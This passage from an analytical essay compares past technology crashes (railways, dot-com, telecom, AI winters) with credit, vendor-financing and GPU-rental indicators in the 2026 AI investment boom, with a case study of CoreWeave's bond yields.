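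Cotter (2021), in *Off the Rails*, found that when railroads defaulted on their bonds, local banks lost deposits and made fewer loans. Railroad building fell by roughly three-quarters between 1872 and 1875. The depression lasted more than five years, but its length is a poor measure of the harm from the railroad collapse, because the government was also restricting the money supply to return to the gold standard.

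### The dot-com crash

The crash of 2000 is harder to explain, because several plausible triggers arrived within a few months of one another. Their order eliminates some of them:

| Date | Event | Relation to the Nasdaq's peak |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 to February 2000 | The Federal Reserve raises its interest rate from 4.75% to 5.75% in four steps | Before |
| December 1999 to March 2000 | Bans on insider sales expire for more than $200 billion of internet shares | Mostly before |
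| March 10, 2000 | The Nasdaq peaks | – |
| March 20, 2000 | *Barron's* publishes its count of companies running out of cash, and MicroStrategy restates its accounts | Ten days after |
| March to May 2000 | The Federal Reserve raises its rate to 6.5% | After |
| Second half of 2000 | Bond investors turn away from weaker telecom companies | Several months after |
| December 2001 to July 2002 | Enron, Global Crossing and WorldCom go bankrupt | About two years after |

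**Interest rates** rose early enough to have triggered the dot-com crash, but the link is weak. The Nasdaq gained nearly 90% between the first increase and its peak. Share values also depend more on long-term rates than on the Federal Reserve's overnight rate. The yield on ten-year government bonds rose from about 5.9% in June 1999 to 6.7% in January 2000, then slipped to about 6.3% in March, so it was already falling when the crash began. Higher rates may have weakened the boom, but they don't explain why prices started falling when they did.

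*Barron's* examined 207 internet companies and expected 51 of them to run out of cash within a year. The calculation compares a company's cash with how fast it is losing money. A company with $60 million that spends $5 million a month more than it takes in has twelve months left.

The article came out after the peak and relied on accounts that were already public, so it did not start the decline. But it did identify a serious vulnerability in many of these companies. They could survive only by selling more shares or bonds, which became much harder when share prices fell. Amazon had sold about €690 million of bonds in February 2000, just before the market fell. Companies that had planned to raise money in the summer had more difficulty.

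**Insider sales** have been studied the most carefully. When a company first sells shares to the public, its founders, employees and early investors usually agree to a lock-up, a promise not to sell their own shares for about six months. Internet companies typically sold only about a fifth of their shares at first. People who thought the price was absurd could try to sell short, by borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less, but there were few shares to borrow, so optimists largely set the price.

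Ofek and Richardson, in *DotCom Mania*, argue that less optimistic sellers entered the market when the lock-ups that had kept insiders from selling their shares ended. By the summer of 2000, insiders were free to sell almost $300 billion of internet shares. Before the crash, a company's shares fell by as much as a third relative to other internet shares in the months after its lock-up ended. The fall may have been gradual because insiders sold gradually.

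Schultz (2006), in *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*, tested whether shares released by expiring lock-ups caused the 58% fall in internet shares in the five weeks after March 10. If they had, companies whose lock-ups had ended should have fallen the most, but companies with lock-ups still in force did worse. The number and value of lock-ups ending on a given day also explained very little of that day's movement in internet shares. A company's shares did lose about 7% relative to the market in the six days up to the end of its own lock-up, but this effect was far too small to explain the crash.

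Ofek and Richardson's explanation could still hold if falls in some shares frightened the owners of the rest, and they suggest that something like this happened. But the explanation would then depend on a change in investors' mood, which is hard to date or measure. Schultz's results make it doubtful that expiring lock-ups were the main trigger, though they may have slowed the rise in prices beforehand.

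**Accounting restatements** mostly came too late to have ended the dot-com boom. On Monday, March 20, 2000, the software company MicroStrategy announced that it would restate two years of results. Its shares fell 62% that day and the Nasdaq fell about 4%, but the Nasdaq recovered its loss by Friday. When WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had hidden $3.8 billion of costs, the Nasdaq was already about 70% below its peak. The scandals made investors distrust company accounts and probably prolonged the market's fall.

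It is therefore unclear what started the fall in dot-com shares. Higher interest rates and the supply of new shares both came before the peak, and both concern the availability of money. Prices may also have fallen because few buyers were left at those levels, in which case there may have been no separate event that set off the fall.

### Telecom loans and bandwidth prices

Telecom companies had spent far more on physical assets than the dot-coms had. According to Odlyzko, the two largest investment disasters of the period were American long-distance fibre-optic networks and European licences for third-generation mobile phones, which each cost roughly $100 billion.

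Telecom companies justified the fibre with forecasts of demand. WorldCom executives said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a more than twelvefold increase each year. Traffic was actually about doubling each year, far too slowly to fill the cables. By estimates at the time, under 5% of American long-distance fibre was in use. Engineers were also finding ways to send much more data through each strand.

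Bandwidth prices on busy routes fell by about 90% between 2000 and 2002. Falling prices need not hurt sellers if traffic grows fast enough. If traffic doubles, revenue rises by 20% when the price falls by 40%, but drops by 40% when the price falls by 70%. The debt taken on to lay the cable stays the same in either case.

Equipment makers had kept their sales growing through vendor financing, which meant lending customers the money to buy their equipment. Lucent, one of the largest, had promised its customers about $8 billion of loans by 2000. One borrower was Winstar, which sold high-speed connections to office buildings. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend it more money and Winstar filed for bankruptcy, leaving Lucent with a bad loan and one fewer customer. While the loans lasted, outsiders could easily have overestimated demand from Lucent's sales. Broadcom's loan agreement with Anthropic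 carries the same kind of risk.

A loss of credit probably started the telecom bust. Bond investors began refusing to lend to weaker companies in the second half of 2000, before the large bankruptcies and the deepest cuts in equipment orders. But bandwidth prices had been falling for years, and lenders may have pulled back partly for that reason. If so, falling prices hurt telecom companies by causing them to lose credit.

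### The AI downturns

There were no share prices to watch in the first AI downturn, because governments paid for most of the research. The first large funding cut came after an American committee concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess the whole field of AI. The 1973 Lighthill report approved of work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but was much harsher about general-purpose robots, which researchers had hoped would link the two. It judged that AI had fallen far short of its early promises. One of its main technical objections was the combinatorial explosion. A program that weighs ten options at each step has a million sequences to consider when looking six steps ahead and a trillion when looking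 twelve ahead. Methods that worked on small test problems could therefore be useless on real ones.

The council cut its support, and only a few British universities kept substantial AI groups. The American cuts had separate origins, although popular histories sometimes blame Lighthill for the worldwide downturn. A 1969 law limited the Defense Department to research with a direct military purpose, and its research agency, DARPA, was losing patience with speech recognition projects. The common factor was funders' disappointment with the research.

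Businesses joined in during the 1980s by buying expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules obtained from human specialists. The best-known example, XCON, checked customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Programmers often wrote these systems in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on most computers, so Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and a few others sold specialised computers for it at tens of thousands of dollars each.

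By 1987 general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp well enough for much less money, so even customers who were happy with their expert systems might have had no reason to buy another Lisp machine. Customers switched, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year. Symbolics, whose sales had peaked in 1986, lasted until 1993.

Many customers were disappointed with expert systems, which failed on cases their rules didn't cover. Staff also had to keep rewriting the rules as products changed. DARPA began cutting its AI spending in 1987, under an official who thought the field had produced too little for the money. Software companies also found it harder to charge high prices once simple expert-system programs for personal computers were selling for about $100.

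All of this happened within about two years, so the order is uncertain. Cheaper hardware most likely came first, because Lisp machine sales fell while companies were still building expert systems. Cheap workstations hurt the makers of specialised machines even though they helped nearly everyone who used them, which is a reason to ask whose business a fall in hardware prices would hurt now.

The end of the 1980s AI boom would have been hard to time. At a conference in 1984, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, two prominent AI researchers, warned of a coming "AI winter." They were right, but the industry grew quickly for another two or three years.

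### What the comparative histories conclude

William Quinn and John Turner's *Boom and Bust* (2020) examines bubbles over three centuries and likens them to fires. The oxygen is how easily people can trade the asset, the fuel is money and credit, and the heat is speculation, which means buying with the expectation of selling at a higher price. The spark is usually a new technology or a government policy.

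Quinn and Turner argue that a bubble ends when its assets become harder to trade, when money and credit become scarcer, or when speculation fades. Higher interest rates can reduce credit, for instance, and a pause in price rises can discourage speculators, so in their view there is no single trigger to watch for. They also find that bubbles do the most economic damage when banks have financed them. Banks had financed little of the dot-com bubble, which helps explain why the recession after it was mild.

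Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) examines 88 technologies, some of which never produced a bubble. This makes it possible to see what distinguishes bubbles from ordinary booms, which most histories can't show because they look only at bubbles. Four conditions made a bubble more likely: uncertainty about how the technology would make money, specialised companies whose shares the public could buy, inexperienced investors, and a good story about the future.

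These conditions help to explain why a bubble forms. They explain less about its end, though they seem to imply that one danger point comes when actual results replace uncertainty. The railways reached that point in 1849, four years after share prices peaked, when investors could finally compare dividends with what had been promised.

In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied the consequences of crashes using data on 17 countries since 1870. They found that recessions were deeper and recoveries slower when rapid credit growth had accompanied the bubble, and worst when the bubble was in housing. Bubbles in share prices without a credit boom did much less harm.

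This is good evidence that debt is a vulnerability, but it doesn't show that debt starts a crash. Their measure of credit also covers mainly bank lending, so it would miss many of the bonds and private loans that now pay for data centers. None of the three works is meant to tell investors when to sell. Greenwood, Shleifer and You come closer to that question in their study of what follows steep price rises.

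### Which triggers came first

The table compares each case with the five candidate triggers. A call on part-paid shares counts as a credit problem because it demands cash that investors may not have. "Monetisation" means that revenue was too low to justify the investment, and "incidents" includes financial scandals as well as accidents. The dot-com and telecom collapses have separate rows because they seem to have had different triggers.

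| Case | Credit | Hardware prices | Monetisation | Disillusionment | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1845–49 | First mover (probable) | Amplifier | Amplifier | Absent | Amplifier |
| American railroads, 1873 | First mover | Absent | Amplifier | Absent | Amplifier |
| Dot-com shares, 2000 | First mover (disputed) | Absent | Amplifier | Absent | Amplifier |
| Telecom, 2000–02 | First mover (probable) | Amplifier | Amplifier | Absent | Amplifier |
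| AI research, 1970s | Absent | Absent | Absent | First mover | Absent |
| AI industry, late 1980s | Absent | First mover (probable) | Amplifier | Amplifier | Absent |

Credit comes first in three or four of the six cases, including every boom in investors' spending on infrastructure or internet companies. Today's AI boom resembles those investment booms more than it does the research programmes of the 1970s. Disillusionment among users played no visible part in the four, since people kept travelling by train and using the internet. In the 1970s, funders lost faith, rather than a mass of users.

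Some of the labels are debatable. The hardware problem for British railways was expensive construction, whereas in telecom and Lisp machines the product became too cheap. Every amplifier in the incidents column is a financial scandal. The column would be empty if it covered only technical accidents, although accidents did contribute to downturns in nuclear power and cryptocurrency.

The ranking also depends on how far back one looks. Buyers refused Cooke's bonds partly because they doubted the Northern Pacific would earn enough, so a historian could reasonably put monetisation first in 1873. Credit may come first so often because lenders react quickly and leave dated records, while doubts about future revenue build slowly and have no obvious starting date. Hindsight strengthens this tendency, because people who know that a boom ended badly search the preceding months for causes and can nearly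 always find some bad financial news.

None of the six crashes began with a security incident, but with so few cases, that is weak evidence that one couldn't. If security incidents started a quarter of all technology crashes, the chance that none of six independent crashes would begin that way would be 0.75 to the sixth power, or about 18%. The six are also not fully independent, because the dot-com and telecom collapses shared many investors.

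The most serious limitation is that all six cases are booms that ended, so they cannot show how often the same warning signs appeared without a crash. Railway investment barely slowed after the credit crisis of 1847. In the late summer of 1998, Russia's default and the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management frightened lenders and pushed up credit spreads, yet the Nasdaq more than tripled over the next year and a half.

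A fall in share prices can also wrongly suggest that a boom has failed. Share prices collapsed after the early phase of Britain's railway mania in the 1830s. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that the investment, comparable to about $2 trillion in a modern American economy, was eventually profitable. Anyone who called the boom a failure after that first collapse would have been wrong within a few years, and investors who remembered the recovery had a reason to ignore the warnings of 1845.

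## Measuring borrowing costs, debt and share sales

Credit trouble probably came first in most earlier investment booms that collapsed, and the AI boom needs more outside money each year. Bond prices also show changes in borrowing costs every day, while companies report revenue and investment only once a quarter.

### How dearer money stops construction

When interest rates rise, a company with fixed-rate bonds pays the higher rate when it replaces a maturing bond or borrows more to keep building. Its payments on bonds it has already sold don't change. Suppose a neocloud owes $10 billion at 10% and a fifth of the debt matures this year. If it replaces that fifth at 15%, its yearly interest rises from $1 billion to $1.1 billion, which it can probably afford.

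But if it had also planned to borrow for new chips, and those chips would earn less than 15%, it cancels the order. Construction can therefore stop well before anyone goes bankrupt.

Lenders may also refuse to lend at any interest rate, and the company then defaults unless it has enough cash to repay the maturing bond. Either way, chipmakers and construction firms lose revenue and their shares fall. Lenders also become more cautious about the next neocloud, which offers the same kind of chips as collateral.

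Investors who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell. Morningstar reported in November 2026 that the Bank of England had found that hedge funds amplified recent market swings by cutting their borrowing, although the effect on broader markets was small.

### Free cash flow and bond sales

A company's cash flow statement lists both parts of free cash flow, usually as cash from operating activities and purchases of property and equipment. Oracle's free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion in its latest quarter, on $28.5 billion of capital expenditure, according to Kiplinger. Its operations therefore brought in about $23.1 billion, and the other $5.4 billion had to come from elsewhere. Oracle already had about $125 billion of debt.

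Free cash flow for a single quarter can mislead. If customers pay in advance, the payment counts as operating cash before the company provides the service. Leased equipment may never appear as a purchase, so leasing more and buying less can improve free cash flow without reducing the company's commitments to future payments. It is safer to add up four quarters and check how much of the cash came from prepayments.

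The next step is to check how the company covers the shortfall. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds sold, which are bonds that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Including chipmakers and data center operators, the total is more than the British government borrows. In September the Bank had put global debt financing AI at $450 billion, double the figure a year earlier, according to the Turkish newspaper report *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı* (Oral, 2026).

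Bond sales can fall because companies need less money or because lenders are turning them away. Credit spreads help to tell which. If spreads widen as sales fall, lenders are probably pulling back, and if spreads narrow, the companies probably need less money. The hyperscalers' bond sales had not fallen by late November. Their total for the year had grown from $159 billion at midyear to more than $300 billion, so they were borrowing about as fast after the October scare as before it.

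They did so even though interest rates were rising. Ma (2026) reported in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* that by mid-October the Federal Reserve was raising its rate again, and that the war with Iran and high oil prices had pushed bond yields to their highest in more than 20 years. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may also be pushing yields up, because it increases the demand for capital.

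Higher interest payments alone are unlikely to stop the hyperscalers from investing. An extra percentage point on $305 billion of bonds costs about $3 billion a year, less than half a percent of what they are spending on AI infrastructure. Higher rates can also hurt their share prices by raising the discount rate. Interest payments matter much more to companies with small profits and large debts.

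### Credit spreads and default insurance

A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it now and holds it until the company repays the debt. One of CoreWeave's bonds pays $9.625 a year for every $100 of debt. If it had one year left, a buyer who paid $100 would earn 9.625%, and a buyer who paid $95.33 would earn 15%. With six years left, the price would have to fall to about $80 for a buyer to earn 15%.

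In mid-October the US government was paying a little over 5% on ten-year bonds, so a 15% yield meant a credit spread of roughly ten percentage points.

Bonds below investment grade, known as junk bonds, yielded 8.41% on average that week, the highest in 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). CoreWeave's bond, also a junk bond, yielded over six percentage points more than that. A gap like this suggests trouble at one borrower, whereas wariness of risk in general among lenders is more likely to show up as a rise in the average.

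A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's default, for which the buyer pays a yearly fee. Traders quote the fee in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about 1,200 basis points in mid-October, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). At that rate, insuring $10 million of the debt would cost about $1.2 million a year.

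A rough formula turns the fee into a chance of default:

yearly chance of default = yearly fee / share of the debt lost in a default

Traders often assume that lenders lose 60% of what they are owed when a borrower defaults. The formula then gives CoreWeave a yearly chance of default of 12% / 0.6, or 20%, and a chance of about two in three of defaulting within five years. If lenders lost 80%, the yearly chance would be 15%.

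These numbers are almost certainly too high as forecasts, because sellers of the insurance want a profit for taking the risk and charge more when few others are willing to sell. Changes in the fee are more informative than the probability it seems to imply.

### CoreWeave in October 2026

CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). On October 13 and 14, investors sold its bonds heavily and pushed the yield above 15%. Phillips and Peck (2026) reported in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that the company's shares fell about 15.5% on October 14, their worst day since February.

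Nobody identified a clear cause for the rise in CoreWeave's bond yields. On the morning of October 14, US inflation came in higher than expected, and the yield on ten-year government bonds briefly passed 5.30%. It fell back by the end of the day, apparently because worried investors were buying government bonds for safety, but some CoreWeave bonds still yielded 15–16% that week. A general rise in rates also can't explain most of the change since June. The average junk bond's yield can't have risen as much as CoreWeave's, because it would have had to start at about 3%, less than the government was paying.

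CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company. He also said the company's backlog of contracted revenue was more than enough to support its debts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said CoreWeave needed no financial backstop and that "Their cost of capital is actually decreasing." Nvidia supplies CoreWeave's chips and owns some of its shares, so Huang had an interest in calming investors.

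Huang's claim could still be true. CoreWeave's interest payments on its old bonds don't change with their market yield, and it can borrow more cheaply when it offers collateral. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the data center company Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion in June at 7% for a site built for CoreWeave, compared with 10% the previous November. If cheaper secured loans make up more of the debt, the average cost falls even while unsecured bonds do badly. The secured loans may even contribute to the bonds' poor performance, because secured lenders have first claim on the chips and customer payments if CoreWeave fails.

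Intrator's argument is harder to accept as it stands. Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that the backlog was $132.5 billion at the end of September, nearly three times the company's $46.9 billion of debt. But the backlog is revenue that CoreWeave can earn only by building and running data centers.

In the third quarter, the company made $207 million of operating profit on $3.66 billion of revenue, and its interest expense was $846 million. At that margin, the whole backlog would produce about $7.5 billion of operating profit, enough to cover a little over two years of interest at the third-quarter rate. The margin will probably improve as new data centers fill up, so this profit estimate is probably low, but the company depends on that improvement.

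CoreWeave's results on November 10 showed how a company can respond to expensive credit without building less. Its finance chief said it would sell no more unsecured debt from the parent company through 2027 at current yields. Instead, it planned to borrow at about 7–7.5% through a loan backed by customer contracts, and expected about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits within three months. It had also raised $4.2 billion from convertible notes, bonds that investors can exchange for shares, and set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares. It forecast capital expenditure of $37–39 billion for 2026.

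Bond investors remained worried about CoreWeave. In late November, its unsecured notes due in 2031 traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. The high yields had so far closed off this source of money and made the company more dependent on its customers and secured lenders.

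If CoreWeave stopped building altogether, the direct loss of spending would be modest, because its capital expenditure is about a twentieth of what the five largest cloud companies are spending on AI infrastructure. CoreWeave's failure would do more damage if it made lenders refuse to lend to other neoclouds, or if creditors sold its chips cheaply and reduced the value of the chips that other lenders hold as collateral.

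### Commitments outside the balance sheet

The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' combined debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, counting Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Besides bonds, the total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

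The $4 trillion includes purchase commitments, which oblige companies to pay for chips or electricity that they will then receive and can use, and guarantees, which may never cost anything. The total is therefore not a loss or even ordinary debt. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments would make up nearly a quarter of it if the Bank counts them in the same way.

The guarantees are nonetheless a particular worry because they would most likely come due when demand for AI was weak and hyperscalers could least easily spare the money. A hyperscaler often leaves the borrowing to a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own one project. Suppose such a company borrows $10 billion to build a data center and rents it to the hyperscaler. The hyperscaler promises the lenders that the building will be worth at least $8 billion if it moves out. If the hyperscaler leaves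 and the building is worth only $5 billion, it owes $3 billion. It would be most likely to leave when demand for AI was weak, which is also when the building would be worth least.

An outsider can find some of these promises in the notes to a company's accounts, usually under leases, commitments and guarantees. The useful comparison is between the amount due in each of the next few years and the company's cash from operations. A commitment of $100 billion spread over 20 years is much easier to meet than one of $40 billion due next year.

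Private credit, which consists of loans from investment funds, is even harder to track because the loans rarely trade and so have no daily price. The investment firm Carlyle estimates that private credit could finance roughly $1 trillion of AI infrastructure, and it advises lenders to limit how much they put into AI before construction accelerates further.

Some lenders already seem to want less exposure to AI. Faisal mentions reports that Citi and JPMorgan were offering portfolios of AI loans to other investors, and that some private credit funds had become choosier about data centers. Banks often sell loans simply to make room for new ones, so this is weak evidence of alarm.

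### When the supplier lends the money

Broadcom's agreement to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward a $125 billion lease of chips shows how vendor financing affects reported sales. Suppose that Broadcom lends the full amount and receives the whole $125 billion, which simplifies the real arrangement:

1. Broadcom lends Anthropic $42 billion. It now has $42 billion less cash and a promise of repayment.
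2. Anthropic adds $83 billion from its own funds and from other lenders and investors, and pays Broadcom $125 billion over the life of the lease.
3. Broadcom reports $125 billion of sales, but $42 billion of that is its own money coming back.

Only $83 billion came from sources other than the supplier. The loan let Broadcom report $42 billion of sales without finding another buyer or another lender for this buyer.

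The effect on growth can be larger. If Broadcom had sold Anthropic $60 billion of chips in the previous period without any loan, its reported sales to Anthropic would have grown by 108%, but the part paid for with outside money would have grown by only 38%.

If Anthropic repays the loan with interest, the sales were genuine and Broadcom just waited for some of its money. If Anthropic fails and Broadcom recovers half the loan, Broadcom loses $21 billion and a major customer. Lucent lost both money and customers this way after lending to telecom companies.

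There is a good case that such deals are ordinary trade credit. Makers of cars, tractors and aircraft engines have long lent to their customers. A supplier may also judge the risk better than a bank, because it knows what the equipment is worth and who else might want it. Unlike many of the telecom start-ups, Anthropic already has a large business, selling AI models.

Kiplinger reports that Wall Street banks and the investment firm Blackstone were arranging a separate $60 billion debt package to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If independent lenders accept similar risks on similar terms, Broadcom is probably not just propping up its own sales.

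The comparison with tractors is weaker in two respects. A tractor maker lends to thousands of farmers, most of whom will repay even in a bad year, while Broadcom would be lending up to $42 billion to one company. The tractor maker can also usually resell a defaulting farmer's tractor to another farmer. If a large AI developer defaulted, Broadcom would have to find a new user for a great many chips at once, probably while demand for them was falling.

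Suppliers can also buy shares in their customers, which has a similar effect on sales. *Investors Are Getting Palpably Nervous About the AI Industry's Financial Situation* (Tangermann, 2026) describes large AI companies investing in start-ups that spend the money on the investors' own services. The customer never has to repay such an investment, so it is less likely to default, but the sales still depend on the supplier's money. A supplier can also guarantee a customer's debts, which requires no payment at first. According to Faisal, the Bank of England also pointed to Nvidia's support for companies across the AI supply chain, which has led some investors to speak of a "Bank of Nvidia".

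Kiplinger treats vendor financing as a warning sign when the loans fund "a large share" of a supplier's AI revenue, or when a customer who borrowed from its supplier misses a payment. Testing the first condition requires a number, and a quarter of the year's AI sales would be reasonable. The share is the total of the supplier's new loans to customers, new investments in them and newly guaranteed debts, divided by its AI sales. A missed payment is clearer but comes late, since a struggling customer will usually ask for easier terms first.

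### New shares

In 2026 Alphabet sold $85 billion of new shares, and SpaceX raised $75 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Kiplinger describes both as records. In October Anthropic was also preparing an IPO, and prospective investors reportedly valued it at $1.8–2 trillion. At that valuation, selling 1% of the company would raise $18–20 billion from investors.

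In simple theory, selling new shares should not lower the share price. If a company worth $1,000 has 100 shares, each is worth $10. If it sells ten more at $10, it has $100 of extra cash and is worth $1,100, so each of the 110 shares is still worth $10. Existing owners lose only if the company wastes the money or sells the shares too cheaply.

In practice, prices often fall when a company sells new shares, partly because managers know more about their company than outsiders do and prefer to sell when the price is high. Investors may therefore take a large sale as a sign that the shares are expensive. Buyers may also have to sell other shares to raise the money. For example, a fund that wants to keep a fixed proportion of its money in AI has to sell some of its existing AI shares, such as Nvidia's, to buy Anthropic's. If other investors will take those shares only at a discount, the new supply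 also lowers the share prices of companies that didn't issue any.

The size of this effect is uncertain. SpaceX and Alphabet raised $160 billion between them by selling shares. The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that each dollar moving into or out of the stock market changes its total value by about five dollars. By that estimate, which other economists dispute, the two sales would have lowered share values by about $800 billion. That is a noticeable drag, but companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week of November.

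More shares can reach the market later, when founders and employees become free to sell. Evidence from the dot-com crash suggests that these sales have little effect on the whole market, even if they hurt the individual company. Buybacks take shares off the market, so the best measure is new shares sold minus shares bought back. When Alphabet stopped its buybacks, the market lost a regular buyer and also had new shares to absorb.

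One warning sign, according to Kiplinger, is a run of very large share sales in which the shares are priced above the expected range and jump on their first day. This would suggest that investors have become careless, which can continue for a long time. Postponed sales, by contrast, suggest that money is already becoming scarce. In October several companies delayed their IPOs, including Firmus, an Australian data center operator backed by Nvidia.

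### Which measures move early

| Measure | Where to find it | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Credit spreads | The US regulator FINRA's bond trading data; averages on the St. Louis Fed's FRED website | Early, with daily figures but many false alarms |
| Credit default swaps | Financial news; complete data usually need a subscription | Early, but few trades can move the price |
| Postponed bond or share sales | Financial news | Fairly early |
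| Free cash flow | Companies' cash flow statements | Shows a vulnerability, often years ahead |
| Commitments and vendor loans | Notes to companies' accounts | Show how bad a fall could be |
| New share sales | Prospectuses and quarterly reports | Show enthusiasm, but say little about timing |
| Total bond sales | Central bank reports and financial news | Mostly confirm that credit has become scarce |
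| Missed payments and cancelled orders | Company announcements | Confirm that the damage has begun |

Credit spreads give early warning mainly of a fall in investment. In October they gave little or no warning of the fall in share prices, since chip shares had already fallen for four trading days when the two days of heavy selling in CoreWeave's bonds began. A shareholder could have learned as much from share prices, but a company that builds power stations would still have had time to prepare for fewer orders.

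False alarms are also a serious problem. Borrowing costs fell from 10% to 7% between November 2025 and June 2026, so anyone who had treated the original 10% as the beginning of the end would have looked wrong. Ma lists several other scares since 2022, including DeepSeek's release of a cheap Chinese model and the growth of hyperscalers' debt, after which AI shares rose to new highs. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, asked how many supposed warning signs investors had already been through. But he still expected rising rates to cause trouble eventually for the most speculative builders, though he didn't know whether the breaking point was the current rate or a quarter or half a point higher.

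One way to reduce false alarms is to count borrowing trouble as a warning sign only when it spreads from the weakest borrowers to stronger ones. By early November, insurance against default was becoming more expensive even for the strongest AI companies, according to *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026). That insurance had started out cheap, though, and insuring CoreWeave's debt still cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's. The Bank of England found wider spreads among lower-rated AI borrowers but limited effects elsewhere. In the second half of November, SpaceX arranged $32 billion of debt for access to chips, so lenders were still willing to finance at least some very large AI projects.

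## Measuring hardware prices

A fall in AI chip rents reduces neoclouds' revenue and can also make it harder for them to borrow, because lenders who accept the chips as collateral depend on what the chips can earn. But hardware prices are harder to interpret than bond yields, because a change that hurts one part of the AI industry usually helps another.

### Why falling rents can be good or bad news

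| | Chip rents fall | Prices of new chips and memory rise |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that rent out chips | Lose revenue | Pay more to expand, but the chips they already own gain value |
| Their lenders | Hold collateral that is worth less | Hold collateral that is worth more |
| AI developers | Save money | Pay more, once their contracts come up for renewal |
| Chip and memory makers | May lose orders later | Earn more |

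In the autumn of 2026, prices moved against AI developers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the rent for Nvidia's B200 chip rose by 48% from late August to late November, while the prices Anthropic charges to use its models fell by 49%.

The rent for an old chip can fall because better chips arrive or because there is a glut, meaning more chips than customers want at anything like current rents. Suppose an old chip rents for $3 an hour, and a new one does three times as much work for $6. The same work now costs $2 on the new chip, so customers will pay only about $2 for the old one. Its rent falls by a third even if people are using more computing than ever. A glut could cause the same fall, but the new chip's rent would fall too, and some chips would stand idle.

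### Measures of chip rents

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and the usual measure of hardware prices is the price of renting one for an hour. The chips to follow are Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022; its successor, the H200, which has more memory; and the B200 and B300, from the newer Blackwell generation.

Advertised prices are easy to find but unreliable. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, a website that collects offers from more than 35 providers, has listed an H100 for as little as $0.158 an hour. Few businesses could rely on such an offer, which may cover a single machine that the owner can take back at any moment. Even typical advertised prices are sometimes too high or too low. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, or 29% more, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge,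 With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Indexes of completed deals are better. The data company Ornn publishes one, and Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page links to daily indexes for six kinds of chip. S&P Global, which has long published benchmark prices for oil and gas, began publishing 16 daily GPU prices on December 1. They cover four Nvidia chips and two kinds of rental, one of which the provider can interrupt (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). These prices will be more useful once they have a history.

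All of these indexes draw mostly on neoclouds, although hyperscalers own most of the computing power, and they differ in what they count. Ornn put the H200 at $6.53 in late November, 2.4 times the October index price of the H100. The H200 is largely an H100 with more memory, so some of that difference must come from the indexes rather than the chips. Following one index over time is therefore safer than comparing prices between two.

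### Rents in late 2026

Ornn's figures show rents falling from their peaks in October and November. The table uses readings that *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reported in late November, and the peaks are calculated from the percentage falls.

| Chip | Recent peak | Rent in late November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | About $7.80 (November 11) | $6.53 | 16% |
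| B200 | About $9.95 (November 8) | $9.07 | 9% |
| B300 | About $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |

Better chips don't explain this pattern well, because the newest of the three fell the most in price. Customers may instead have stopped paying extra for the scarcest chip. SpaceX, which rents out computing power, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. The research firm SemiAnalysis told clients it was seeing "signs of a broader pricing cooldown".

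SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rent. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that Anthropic would very probably rent much more and that Google also wanted more, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Musk has an interest in that being true. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month once all the agreed capacity is running, but the agreement allows cancellation at 90 days' notice from early 2027.

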